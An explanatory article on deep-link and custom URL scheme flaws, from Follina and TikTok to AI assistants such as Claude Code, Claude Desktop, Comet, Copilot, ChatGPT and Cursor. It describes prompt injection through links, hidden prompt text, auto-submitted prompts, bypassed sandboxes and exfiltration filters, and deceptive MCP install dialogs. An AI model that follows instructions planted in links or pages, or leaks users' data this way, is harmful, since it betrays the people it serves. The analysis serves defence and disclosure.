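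According to Slashdot's *Malicious Websites Can Initiate Skype Calls On iOS*, Dhanjani reported the behaviour to Apple, which said that apps such as Skype had to ask for permission themselves. Microsoft had taken the same position on Firefox in 2007, but the argument was stronger for Skype, because the link was valid and Skype could detect that it would start a call. Still, a prompt in Safari, like the one it shows today, would have protected users of every app that didn't ask for permission. Zoom's local web server, which let any page start a call until 2019, had a similar fault.

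Steam, the game store and launcher made by Valve, deliberately let links start an installed game with chosen command-line options. In October 2012 Luigi Auriemma and Donato Ferrante of the security company ReVuln showed that web pages could use such links to exploit weaknesses in the games. Some games had an option for writing a log file, which an attacker could use to place harmful commands where Windows would run them later. The games' developers had probably assumed that only the player could set these options. Steam now shows the user any extra options and asks for approval before starting a game from such a link.

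After finding the ms-officecmd flaw, Positive Security thought it very likely that other handlers included with Windows were vulnerable. Less than six months later, in May 2022, researchers found attackers using one. Its scheme opened the Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool, which collects information about a faulty computer for Microsoft's support staff. A malicious Word document could fetch a web page that opened the tool through a link, and the tool would run commands hidden in that link. The flaw, CVE-2022-30190, became known as "Follina". In some cases the victim only had to preview the document in a folder.

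A researcher had sent Microsoft one of these documents in April, but the company at first decided it was not a security issue. On 30 May Microsoft published an advisory that told administrators how to disable the tool's scheme, and on 14 June it released a security update. The update stopped the tool from running the hidden commands, but Office documents could still open it. The advisory's workaround was more thorough because it also stopped documents from opening the tool, which hardly anyone needed them to do.

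### Hostile web pages inside a trusted app

Many apps display web pages in their own windows, using a built-in browser called a web view. The user sees the app's familiar frame and often no address bar. An attacker could use the ms-officecmd handler to make Outlook show a chosen web page as if it were part of the program. The page could contain a copy of Microsoft's login form, and someone who had just clicked an email address would expect Outlook to open. This worked without argument injection, and Positive Security could still do it on fully updated computers when it published its findings in December 2021.

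The danger is greater when the app gives the page extra abilities. On Android, a developer can connect a web view to the app through a JavaScript bridge, which lets scripts on the page call some of the app's own functions. An app may use this to let its own web pages read the user's profile or upload a video. The bridge is safe only if the web view never loads anyone else's pages.

Microsoft's security researchers found that a deep link could make TikTok's Android app load an untrusted web page. The app had a filter meant to reject untrusted sites, but the researchers got past it and loaded a page of their own, which then had access to more than 70 functions. After a single tap on a link, the page could use these functions to obtain the user's login tokens, change the profile, send messages and publish private videos.

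The two versions of the TikTok app, one for East and Southeast Asia and one for other countries, had more than 1.5 billion installations in total. Microsoft reported the flaw, CVE-2022-28799, to TikTok in February 2022 and published an account of it in August, after TikTok had fixed it. Microsoft knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. Verified links would not have prevented an attack, because the harmful link opened the genuine TikTok app.

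### Apps that pass on whatever link they receive

Apps also send links, and many do it carelessly. In January 2021 Positive Security examined how popular desktop apps handled user-supplied links and found code execution flaws in most of the apps, including the messaging app Telegram, the media player VLC and the office suite LibreOffice.

These programs passed any link a user clicked to the operating system, even if it was not a web address. On Windows, such a link could point to a program in a shared folder on the internet, and the system would try to run it. But most of the Windows attacks needed either Java on the victim's computer or the victim's approval in a dialog, so the researchers then looked for a flaw in a built-in handler.

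Links opened in these programs also bypass the prompt a browser shows before opening another app. Positive Security demonstrated the ms-officecmd attack from the mail program Thunderbird as well as from browsers. The usual fix is for the app that displays the link to open only ordinary web addresses, and to refuse all other links or ask the user before opening them.

### The same faults in AI apps

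Many desktop AI assistants are ordinary desktop apps connected to a model, and several use Electron. DeepChat, an open-source assistant that can connect to many models and tools, had a flaw in its custom URL scheme that let a link on any website execute code remotely. OSV's *CVE-2025-55733* (2025) rates its severity 9.6 out of 10. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.3.1. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-55733* (2025), dates from 19 August 2025.

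The cause was similar to TikTok's. A stranger's script could get into the chat window, which had access to an internal channel that DeepChat used to run commands on the computer. Fixing the link did not close the channel, as the later flaws listed in releasealert.dev's *ThinkInAIXYZ/deepchat* show. Script could also get in through the diagrams that DeepChat drew from text in a conversation. The developers released a fix in version 0.3.5, but researchers found other ways in, including one that made DeepChat start a malicious MCP server. Another fix followed in version 0.5.3. As long as the window had this access, a mistake in any feature that displayed outside content could be as serious as the original flaw.

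DeepChat also repeated the fault from Positive Security's survey. The developers had restricted which links the app could pass to the operating system, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43899*, the restriction did not cover links that opened in a new window. A link in a model's reply could open that way, so an attacker who could influence what the model wrote did not need a website. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43899* (2026) dates the disclosure to 11 May 2026, and version 1.0.4-beta.1 contains the fix.

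In August 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-54063* (2025) described a link flaw in Cherry Studio, another desktop app for using several models. The flaw allowed remote code execution after one click in versions 1.4.8 to 1.5.0, and the developers fixed it in 1.5.1. Two months later, OSV's *CVE-2025-61929* (2025) described a separate flaw in the app's install links. Install links have also caused problems for the coding agent Cursor.

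### How Claude Code read a prompt as settings

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which programmers mostly use from a terminal, a window for typed commands. A link using its custom scheme can start a new session with a request already in the input box. Pre-filling the request is meant as a precaution, since the user can read the text before sending it. In May 2026 the security researcher Joernchen disclosed a flaw that bypassed this precaution by letting a link run commands before the user sent anything.

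Several components handled the link, and the mistake was in one of the last:

1. The URL handler started Claude Code and passed the link's text on the command line, as the value of the option that fills the input box.
2. Claude Code needed some of its settings very early, before its main parser had worked out which parts of the command line were options and which were values. A smaller parser therefore looked for the settings first.
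3. This early parser searched the whole command line for anything that began like the settings option. It did not check whether the text was really an option or only part of the request.
4. If the request contained text in that form, Claude Code loaded it as settings.
5. Settings can include hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. An attacker's command could therefore run as soon as the session opened.

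Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a project's folder. If the link named a project that the user already had on the computer and had approved, the command ran without any warning.

Aikido's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026) lists versions up to 2.1.117 as affected. Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2.1.118 by stopping the early parser from taking settings from another option's value. A software package file kept by the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives that version's build date as 22 April 2026, about three weeks before the disclosure.

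Firefox's handler had failed because the link split into several arguments. Claude Code received the link's text in one piece, in line with the 2007 advice, but its own code then parsed the text incorrectly. The command ran before the model received the request, so training the model against prompt injection would not have helped. Ordinary input handling was enough to fix the flaw. The fix doesn't affect what happens if the input box contains a harmful request in plain English and the user sends it.

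### Which remedies still work for a prompt

The most reliable fixes keep the link's text separate from commands. A launcher can pass the link as a single argument, after the marker that ends the options, and each program that receives it can keep track of which option a value belongs to. Starting the next program directly, rather than through a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), also helps, because a shell gives special meaning to many punctuation marks and can run part of the link as a command.

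These measures work as well for a prompt as for a meeting number, because they don't depend on what the text means. But they have to cover every value in a command, including those that don't come from the link. NVD's *CVE-2026-35020* describes another Claude Code flaw, in which the part that opens a terminal for a deep link built a shell command from a setting on the user's computer. Only someone who could already change that setting could exploit the flaw, so a web page couldn't do it with a link alone. Even when a request arrives safely, a model that has a tool for running shell commands may write a harmful command after reading it.

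Strict parsing is still useful for the parts of a link other than the request. A link to a coding agent may also name a folder or project, and the app can require each name to have an exact form. It can also reject fields it doesn't recognise and refuse links that contain the same field twice. Electron's experience suggests that rules describing what is allowed work better than lists of what is forbidden. Strict parsing doesn't help with the request itself, which is free text, though a length limit makes the request easier for the user to read.

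Before the model is involved, the app can still restrict links to a short list of permitted actions. It might let a link open a new conversation and place text in the input box, but not change settings, grant permissions or add tools. Such a list would have been a second barrier in the Claude Code case if the developers had enforced it where the program loads settings. Once the user sends the text, any further limit has to apply to the model's tools.

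The same approach works well for links that the agent's own app opens. An assistant can allow ordinary web addresses and block other schemes, whether the link came from a person or from the model. DeepChat's developers had the right rule but didn't apply it to one of the routes to the operating system, so the check belongs at the single point where all links leave the app. An ordinary web address can still lead to a malicious site or contain private data added by the model.

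Confirmation is the remedy that changes most when a link opens an agent. The iPhone's prompt before a phone call worked because the number and the word "call" described the whole action. Steam's dialog could show the exact options for a game, although a player might not understand them. An agent can show the full text of a request and label it as coming from a link. According to NewReleases' *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.162*, Claude Code now keeps its warning about such text below the input box until the user acts, whereas in earlier versions the warning could scroll out of view. At that point the user can judge the request but not the resulting actions, because the model has not chosen them yet. The app can ask again when the model tries to delete a file or send a message, and name the file or the recipient.

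## Links that carry a prompt

A user can judge the request in a link only if the app shows the text before sending it to the model, as when it pre-fills the input box instead of submitting the request automatically. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found links that made ChatGPT, Perplexity's Comet browser, Claude Desktop and Microsoft Copilot act on a stranger's request without waiting for the user. Claude's website waited but hid part of the request.

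### Why assistants accept prompts in links

Most major assistants accept a prompt in a link, as Microsoft (2026) noted in its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons. One reason is to let users share prompts. According to Microsoft's *Share your best prompts with others*, a Microsoft 365 Copilot user can copy a link to a prompt they like and paste it into a Teams chat. The coding agent Cursor has similar links, and Cursor's *Deeplinks* includes a sample prompt for finding one bug in the user's code.

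Links also save work on repeated tasks. Someone can bookmark a prompt they use every morning, and a company can build prompts into its own tools. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests putting links in runbooks, the written procedures engineers follow when something breaks. The link opens the affected service's code with a diagnostic request already in the input box. A link in a monitoring alert can open a prompt to investigate a particular metric, and one in a failed-test notice can include the name of the failed job.

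Search is the best argument for auto-submit. OpenAI's Chrome extension, *ChatGPT search*, makes ChatGPT the browser's default search engine, and a Perplexity extension does the same for Perplexity's assistant. When the user types a question in the address bar and presses Enter, the browser opens a web address that contains the question. Pressing Enter again on the assistant's page would be annoying and would protect nobody, since the user wrote the question.

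In *Let users share and auto-submit AI Studio prompts with a simple URL*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ruan_Spies asked for links that would fill in a prompt and possibly submit it, and noted that the app-building service Lovable already offered both. According to Craft's *Deep Links*, a link to its desktop agent, Craft Agents, can either pre-fill a message or send it immediately. The person who writes the link therefore decides whether the app waits for the user.

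Cursor was more cautious at first and allowed only links it had generated itself, such as those in its code review reports, to put a prompt in its input box. In the forum thread *New Deep Link to Trigger Agent Requests*, a user asked for links that would do this from a web page. According to the reply, Cursor restricted the links because an attacker could write one telling the agent to download and run a harmful program. Cursor now lets anyone create prompt links, but the user has to review and confirm the prompt.

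Convenience is a good reason to accept prompts in links, but a weaker reason to submit them automatically. These links save time mostly because the user doesn't have to find the right project and write the prompt, and pressing Enter takes only a moment. Unattended automation has to start without a keypress, but it doesn't need a link that any web page can open. For example, a script can run Claude Code directly in its non-interactive mode.

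### Hidden text in Claude's web chat

A link can open a new chat on Claude's website with a prompt already in the input box. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), which Oasis Security published on 18 March, describes how an attacker could hide instructions in that prompt.

This happened because the input box did not show certain formatting code. The site still sent that code to Claude with the visible text, including any instructions an attacker had put inside the code. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) gives a harmless example in which the user sees a request to summarise the news, but Claude also receives a request for ten jokes about horses.

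Claude can search a user's earlier conversations, so the hidden text could do damage even if the user had connected no other tools. In the researchers' demonstration, Claude uploaded one of the user's earlier prompts about health to an account the researchers controlled. Claude runs code in a sandbox that blocks most outside connections, but it sent the data out through one that was permitted. If the user had connected files or company accounts, the hidden text could have made Claude use those too.

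The hidden text appeared in the conversation after the user sent it, so an attentive user would have noticed something odd, but possibly too late to prevent the upload.

The researchers also found a way to get people to open the link. Anthropic's claude.com site forwarded visitors to any address named in a link, so an attacker could buy a Google ad that showed the claude.com address but led to the prepared chat. The attacker could target specific people by uploading their email addresses. The victim still had to send a prompt they hadn't typed, which might put off someone who had only searched for Claude. A button that promised a summary would give them more reason to press Enter.

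Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Oasis Security published its findings. Anthropic was still working on the forwarding flaw and the route out of the sandbox when the findings came out, and had dealt with the forwarding flaw by July.

### Claude Desktop sent the text at once

On 15 July 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a related flaw in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for Mac and Windows. Links using the app's custom URL scheme could carry a prompt, just as the website's links could. According to *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026), the app sent this prompt to the model as soon as the link opened, so the user had no chance to read it first.

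The prompt appeared in the conversation afterwards, but Claude Desktop showed only the opening lines of a long message until the user expanded it. An attacker could start with a harmless request and put the real instructions further down, in the hidden part.

Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes the consequences for the standard app and for installations that add Anthropic's Filesystem Server, a popular MCP server that lets Claude read and write files on the computer.

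| | Standard install | With the Filesystem Server |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude could reach | Earlier conversations and Claude's memory of the user | The same, plus files in the folders open to the server |
| What an attacker could do | Copy private conversations to an outside account | Also read and change files, and eventually run code on the computer |
| What the user had to do after the link opened | Nothing | Nothing for reading files if the app didn't ask permission; for running code, ask Claude for a program and then run it |

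The attack ran code indirectly because the app may ask the user to approve each file change, depending on its settings. In the demonstration, Claude did nothing suspicious until the user asked it to write a program later in the same session. Claude then added code that would connect to an attacker's computer. The user approved the change because they had asked for the program, and the added code ran when they ran the program.

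Luz writes that the click is the whole attack. This fairly describes how conversations were stolen, though a desktop browser would normally have asked first whether to open Claude. Running code depended more on chance, because the victim needed the Filesystem Server and had to ask Claude for a program before the session ended. An attacker who sent the link to many programmers could expect this to work on some of them.

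Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2321, which pre-fills the prompt and waits for the user to send it. Another researcher had reported the flaw before Oasis Security did. The fix did not require changing the model. As Luz points out, the assistant had followed the prompt as designed, and the failure was in the app, which had passed on the prompt without any sign that a person had written it or agreed to send it.

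### CometJacking

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that users can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. The security company LayerX found that Comet treated part of a link's URL as instructions to the assistant. The same link could make the assistant search its memory and the connected services instead of the web. LayerX named the attack CometJacking.

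In LayerX's tests, one link made Comet copy messages from the user's email account and send them to LayerX's server, and another did the same with calendar invitations. Perplexity's safeguard against sending out sensitive data failed to detect the data after the assistant had disguised it on the attacker's instructions. A web page could also redirect the browser to the link without the user clicking it.

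LayerX reported the flaw to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity saw no security risk and marked the report "Not Applicable". Its position had changed by 7 October, according to the TIME article *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025). A spokesperson told TIME that LayerX's report was poorly worded and that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification. The spokesperson also said that Perplexity had later found the issue independently and patched it, and that nobody had exploited it. The published statement did not explain how the patch worked.

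Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, used CometJacking as evidence that AI systems are not ready to be personal assistants. Like David C, Schneier traces prompt injection to the way current language models work, which helps explain why Comet obeyed the instructions once its model received them. But Comet's developers had let links pass instructions to the assistant, and they could change that without solving prompt injection in general.

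### An undocumented option in Copilot

An ordinary link to the website of Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, only filled in the prompt without running it. But Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that adding an undocumented option to the link made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded.

The researchers, from the data security company Varonis, learned of the option when they asked Copilot about running prompts automatically. Its explanation of why this was impossible included the option and a list of protections that were supposed to have disabled it. A model's account of its own software can be wrong, so it isn't clear whether Microsoft had tried to turn the option off.

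A prompt that ran this way could use the victim's earlier chats and any connected services, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Copilot could then send data to an outside server by fetching web pages. Closing the tab immediately after it loaded did not stop the prompt.

Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* identifies it as CVE-2026-24301. Microsoft's advisory rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.8 out of 10, and recorded no exploitation. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

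Varonis describes the flaw mainly as a danger to companies. But it affected the consumer service, so companies would have been at risk chiefly through employees who used personal Copilot accounts for work or connected them to work data. Varonis had already published two other Copilot flaws that year, Reprompt and SearchLeak.

Microsoft's advisory credits Anshuman Goel of Microsoft, Spandan Pokhrel, and Lior Adar of Varonis with finding the Copilot flaw. Two groups also found the Claude Desktop flaw independently. There is no sign that criminals used the Copilot flaw, but they could probably have found it too.

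CoSnitch also shows that pre-filling a prompt by default is not enough if another part of the link can override that default. Developers can avoid this by having the app record which prompts came from links and not send them until the user acts, whatever else the links contain.

### How ChatGPT changed its links

ChatGPT's website used to auto-submit as well. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) warned that a link could plant instructions in the assistant's memory, or ask it to summarise a hostile page that contained further instructions. Tenable, a security company, reported the problem on 15 April 2025, and it took OpenAI almost three months to settle on a fix:

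| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April | Tenable reports the problem |
| 22 April | OpenAI begins releasing a fix, to 1% of users |
| 30 April | OpenAI says the fix has reached everyone |
| 6 May | Tenable finds that the problem persists |
| 8 May | OpenAI asks Tenable for ideas, and Tenable suggests some |
| 11 July | OpenAI says it has added protections against auto-submission, three days before Tenable's planned publication |

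The later fix uses information that browsers can send when they request a page, showing whether the visit began on the same site, on a different site or with a direct action by the user, such as typing an address or choosing a bookmark. An assistant's website can then immediately submit a question the user typed in the address bar, but hold back a prompt that arrived through another site's page. Tenable's advisory doesn't give OpenAI's exact rule.

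This is a sensible compromise between search and safety, but the browser's information identifies only the kind of visit, not the author of the prompt. A link in a mail program doesn't start on a web page, so some browsers may report it the same way as a typed address. A bookmark also counts as the user's own action, even if a stranger wrote the saved prompt.

OpenAI may have become stricter since then. In January 2026, *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (eeriemyxi, 2026) reported that ChatGPT put a link's text in the input box but did not send it, for security reasons. This is a note by the developer of a small browser add-on, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI.

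### Custom schemes and web links

The Claude Desktop link used a custom scheme, while the links to Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude's web chat were ordinary web addresses. Each kind of link reaches the assistant by a different route and has some security advantages.

| | Custom scheme, opening an installed app | Web link, opening the assistant's site |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The operating system finds and starts the app | The browser loads the page |
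| Question before opening | A desktop browser normally asks; a mail or chat program may not | None |
| What the assistant can learn about the link's origin | Usually nothing | Whether the visit came from another site |
| How a fix reaches users | Through an app update | Through a change on the vendor's servers |

Websites can also refuse to display links with custom schemes. GitHub, the code-hosting site, does this in project descriptions, discussions and wikis, where a Claude Code link appears as plain text with its address removed. This keeps strangers from posting clickable links to the agent but also blocks legitimate ones. Anthropic advises people sharing a link there to post it as text that readers can copy. A web link to an assistant looks like any other web address, so a site would have to block it specifically.

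Some vendors offer both custom-scheme links and web links. Cursor's prompt links can use its custom scheme or go through a page on cursor.com that offers to open the app. According to Anthropic, either a custom-scheme link or a verified link can open a coding session in the Claude phone app.

The receiving app or website gets the same text whichever route the link takes, and its developers have to decide whether to send that text automatically. Anthropic's website pre-filled the prompt, while its desktop app auto-submitted it. Changing the route, even to a verified link, would not have fixed either product.

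### What the assistants do now

Pre-filling the prompt has become the usual choice in the vendors' documentation. Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* describes it for ordinary chats, coding sessions and Cowork, Claude's mode for office tasks. OpenAI describes a link's prompt as the initial text of the input box in Codex, its coding agent. Qoder, another coding agent, adds a confirmation step. According to its documentation, it shows the user the text and asks for confirmation before putting it in the input box, and it doesn't send it.

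| App | Documentation | Prompt from a link | Limits and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Anthropic | Pre-fills | Cuts the text at about 14,000 characters, and asks before using any folder named in the link |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Pre-fills | Labels the prompt as coming from an external link, with an extra warning above 1,000 characters |
| Codex app | OpenAI | Places the text in the input box | |
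| Cursor | Cursor | Pre-fills, and requires the user to confirm | Limits the whole link to 8,000 characters |
| Qoder | Qoder | Shows the text, then pre-fills after confirmation | Requires the user to be logged in |
| Craft Agents | Craft | Pre-fills, or sends at once if the link says so | |

When a link names a folder, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm it every time, even if the user has trusted that folder before. In the Claude Code flaw that Joernchen disclosed, a link could avoid a warning by naming a project the user had already approved. Asking again lets the user trust a folder without also letting a stranger's link start work there.

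Less public information is available about assistants on the web. Varonis found that Copilot pre-filled the prompt unless the link contained the option that Microsoft has since patched. A contributor to the forum thread *Extension for Gemini Web* wrote that Google's Gemini website had no built-in way to accept a prompt from a link, but the post is undated and Google may have added one since.

### Is pre-fill enough?

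Pre-fill is a large improvement on auto-submit because it gives the user a chance to stop a harmful request. It would have stopped the Claude Desktop attack against anyone who read and understood the prompt. But Claude's web chat already pre-filled prompts when Oasis Security found its first flaw, and reading the input box carefully would not have helped because the box didn't show the harmful part. The box has to show everything the app will send. Luz recommends removing formatting code from a link's text before displaying it.

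People may not read the whole prompt even when all of it is in the box. At about six characters a word, Claude Desktop's limit of 14,000 characters allows more than 2,000 words, or roughly ten minutes of reading. Few people who clicked a link to save time will spend that long checking the prompt. The instructions may also be outside the visible part of the box, so Claude Code shows a long prompt's character count and tells the user to scroll through all of it before pressing Enter. The agent OpenClaw had a similar problem because its confirmation dialog showed only a shortened preview.

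The warning is useful, but a user who sees it on every legitimate link at work may learn to ignore it. A lower length limit would be more reliable for ordinary requests, but it would get in the way of long runbook prompts. For those, Anthropic suggests that a team save the full instructions for Claude in its project as a "skill", so the link only has to name the skill. The user sees a short prompt and has to trust the people who can edit the project, but a stranger who writes a link can't change the saved instructions.

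A short prompt can also be harmful. Tenable gives the example of a link that asks for a summary of a hostile page. The prompt needs no hidden text, and a user could read all of it without seeing anything wrong, because the danger is in the page, which the model reads only after the user presses Enter. Qoder's extra confirmation would not help, since it would show the same innocent-looking request twice.

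Pressing Enter also doesn't change who wrote the prompt. Security Buzz's *PromptFiction Turns Claude Feature Into Attack Vector* makes this point about Anthropic's fix, which put a person back in the process but didn't resolve how an agent can know where an instruction came from. An app could keep labelling the text as coming from a link after the user sends it, and treat the first request in such a session more cautiously. Luz suggests requiring user approval before an agent uses any tool in response to a first prompt. This would have interrupted both Claude attacks before Claude searched the earlier conversations.

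## Links that install tools, and the dialogs that guard them

A link can also add a new tool to an agent. For example, *Integrate Cursor with dbt MCP*, a setup guide from the data software company dbt Labs, has links that connect Cursor to the company's MCP server. Without them, a user would have to find Cursor's settings file and enter the configuration by hand.

These install links can be riskier than links that carry a prompt. The model has to process a prompt before anything happens, but an agent may start a new program as soon as the user approves an installation.

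### From the link to a running program

According to Cursor's *MCP Servers*, an install link for Cursor contains an MCP server's name and configuration, with the configuration in the same format as Cursor's settings file. The configuration includes the command that starts the server if it runs on the user's computer, or a web address if the server is remote.

The security company Proofpoint tested these links for a report on a possible attack. Proofpoint's *CursorJack* describes the installation in six steps:

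1. The user clicks the link.
2. The browser asks whether to open Cursor.
3. Cursor opens a dialog that shows the server's name and configuration, with a warning that the server will run commands with the user's own privileges.
4. The user clicks "Install".
5. Cursor saves the configuration in its settings file.
6. Cursor runs the command, unless the operating system or the company's security software blocks it.

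A program with the user's privileges can usually read and change anything the user can. On a programmer's computer, this may include source code and the keys to company systems. Cursor runs the command again each time it starts, so one approval can have lasting effects. Adding a remote server is less dangerous at first because it doesn't start a program on the computer, but the server's owner could still try to mislead the agent through the tools it supplies.

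The language model plays no part in these six steps, so training it to resist prompt injection doesn't help. Requiring the agent to ask before each tool call doesn't help either, because the new program starts before the agent calls any tool. Protection depends almost entirely on the dialog in step 3, since the browser's question names only Cursor.

### CursorJack

Proofpoint's results apply to Cursor as of 19 January 2026. In the demonstration, a phishing email led to a web page that opened an install link. Once the person at the test computer approved the installation, the researchers could control it. Outlook doesn't make links with Cursor's scheme clickable, but the attack still worked because the email contained an ordinary web link.

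The attack required the user to click a link and approve the installation. The researchers found no way to install a server silently under Cursor's default settings, and they said security software or company policy might block the command even after the user approved it.

They mainly criticized Cursor for showing the same warning for every install link, whether it came from Cursor's own directory of MCP servers or from an attacker. A link could also give its server any name, including that of a well-known Microsoft product, and Cursor did not check whether the server had any connection to Microsoft. A careful user therefore had to judge the installation by its configuration.

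Like most apps that receive links, Cursor had little information about where a link came from. But it could have checked the configuration against its own directory and shown a stronger warning if it found no match. Proofpoint recommends warnings that distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. It compares install links to macros, the small programs inside Office documents. Attackers used to persuade people to turn macros on, so Windows now marks documents from the internet, and Office applies stricter rules to them.

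Proofpoint reported its findings to Cursor before publishing them. Cursor closed the report as out of scope under its policy.

### Dive's missing dialog

Dive is an open-source desktop app that connects language models to MCP servers. In versions before 0.13.0, an install link could add an attacker's server without sufficient confirmation and run commands on the user's computer, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-23523* (2026).

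The Dive app had a confirmation dialog, but it appeared for only one type of server connection. *One-click Remote Code Execution Through Deep Links for MCP Install* explains that another part of the app accepted several other types and could run a command for those too, after a single click on a link and without confirmation. The developers rated the flaw's severity 9.7 out of 10 and fixed it by requiring confirmation.

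The same setting had caused an earlier flaw. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-58176* (2025), a link could run code in versions 0.9.0 to 0.9.3 after one click, or after a malicious website redirected the browser to it. The developers fixed that flaw in version 0.9.4. An app can avoid this kind of mistake by asking the user to confirm when it saves a new server, since every installation must go through that step, whatever its connection type.

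### Dialogs that left out part of the command

In 2025, Cursor's dialog appeared but showed the command without its arguments, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54133*. Arguments determine what a program does. If the program is an ordinary download tool, for example, the arguments determine what it downloads. Even a user who read the whole dialog would have approved something they couldn't see. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

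NVD's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) describes another flaw, in Cursor up to version 1.7.28, that let a specially written link bypass the standard warning and hide the command. The security company Cyata found that the dialog could appear to be for Playwright, a popular browser automation tool, while Cursor ran an attacker's command. The user still had to accept the installation, but had good reason to think it was safe. SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025) reports that Cursor had a patch within two days. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, concluded that in AI code editors "the installation flow becomes a security boundary."

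OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, had a similar problem with links that carry a prompt. The beta version of its Mac app asked the user to approve the prompt but showed only the first 240 characters. Clicking "Run" sent the agent the whole message, so an attacker could hide the real request past the visible text, as in Claude Desktop. NVD's *CVE-2026-26320* notes that the consequences depended on which tools the user had allowed the agent to use, and could include running arbitrary commands.

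The flaw first appeared in OpenClaw version 2026.2.6, and the developers fixed it in version 2026.2.14. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26320* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 February 2026, so the flaw was probably present for only a short time.

### DeepJack

On 15 July 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported another flaw in Cursor's install dialog, which it called DeepJack. According to Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability*, part of the command could be out of view when the user approved it, so someone might see a short, familiar command and approve a longer one that did something else. Adversa AI could also make an install link look like a request to review a colleague's code, which many programmers receive every day. Both versions of the attack still opened the install dialog and needed the user's approval to work.

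Adversa AI considers DeepJack a way around the 2025 fix, which was supposed to let users see a command's arguments. After the fix, the dialog included the arguments but did not reliably show all of them. Adversa AI first observed the problem in version 3.4.20 on Windows 11.

Cursor closed both of Adversa AI's reports as duplicates. It said that another researcher had already reported the disguised link, and that an internal report of 27 April 2026 covered the display problem. Cursor agreed that the cause was the way the dialog displayed long text. On the day of publication, eleven weeks after the internal report, Adversa AI tested the latest version, 3.9.8, and found that the flaw was still there.

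Cursor doesn't appear to have announced a fix since then, though it did change the install dialog in August. In *MCP Installation Deeplink broken*, a post on Cursor's forum, Aditya_Kumar complained that the dialog failed to appear in version 3.15.6. Cursor replied that versions from 3.15.12 onwards had corrected this. Neither post mentions how the dialog displays long commands. Cursor may have fixed DeepJack without saying so, but as of early December 2026 it is safer to assume that the dialog can still hide part of a command. Users can avoid the problem by adding servers by hand, using instructions from the server's own developer.

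### What a complete dialog can tell the user

SEP-1024, a proposal published by Model Context Protocol, would require any app with one-click installation of local servers to show a consent dialog first. The dialog would have to show the exact command "without truncation", all its arguments and a clear warning. SEP-1024 notes that Cursor and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor already had consent dialogs, but argues that other developers might leave them out unless the standard required them.

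A developer can easily test such a rule by opening the dialog with a very long command and checking that the user can read all of it before the "Install" button becomes available. Adversa AI suggests wrapping the text over several lines, or showing the command's length next to a button that displays the full command.

Even so, a user may see the whole command and not understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed commands instead of their effects on the user's files. Long commands were hard to interpret, but short ones could be just as obscure. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

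Install dialogs often can't show users the code they are approving. The sample configuration in Cursor's documentation fetches a software package by name and runs it, which is a common way to start an MCP server. The dialog can show the package's full name, but the code is stored elsewhere, and few users will look it up before they click. Showing the full configuration is still worthwhile because it would have prevented the deception in the Cursor flaws of 2025. But users can't judge from it whether an unfamiliar package is safe, so that judgment falls to whoever verifies the publisher.

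An approval also has to apply only to the configuration the user saw. Cursor once tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name and not its configuration, a 2025 flaw known as MCPoison, according to Tenable. After a user approved a harmless server, an attacker who could edit its configuration could insert a malicious command, and Cursor would run it without asking again. Cursor has fixed the flaw. The attack did not require a link, but for servers installed through one, it also makes sense to show the dialog again whenever the command changes.

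### What links can do in other coding agents

Adversa AI also surveyed the URL handlers of other coding agents and related tools. The products differ mostly in what a link can lead to:

| What a link can lead to | Products |
|---|---|
| A new tool or a command that runs on the computer | Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Warp |
| A new session or plugin, after the user confirms | GitHub Copilot app |
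| Text in the input box, which the user has to send | Claude Code, Claude Desktop, OpenAI Codex |
| A project, a place in the app or a completed login, with no documented way to run code | JetBrains editors, Zed, Cline, Roo Code, Continue.dev |
| Nothing, because the product registers no URL handler | Open Interpreter, browser-use, Cua, Agent-S |

The products in the top row are not equally exposed. Windsurf installs servers only from a curated registry that administrators can restrict, and only after the user makes the final click. For Warp, a terminal program with a built-in agent, Adversa AI noted that a link could run commands but knew of no public attack. Claude Code is in the third row only because Anthropic has fixed the parsing flaw that had let a link run commands before the user sent anything.

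Adversa AI's table has eleven entries for products with a URL handler. The company marks four of them as having a type of link that ends in installing or running something, or five if one includes GitHub's app, which asks first. These counts don't quite support its claim that the majority of mainstream coding agents have such links. The table describes the products as of July 2026, and the company warns that these features change with each release.

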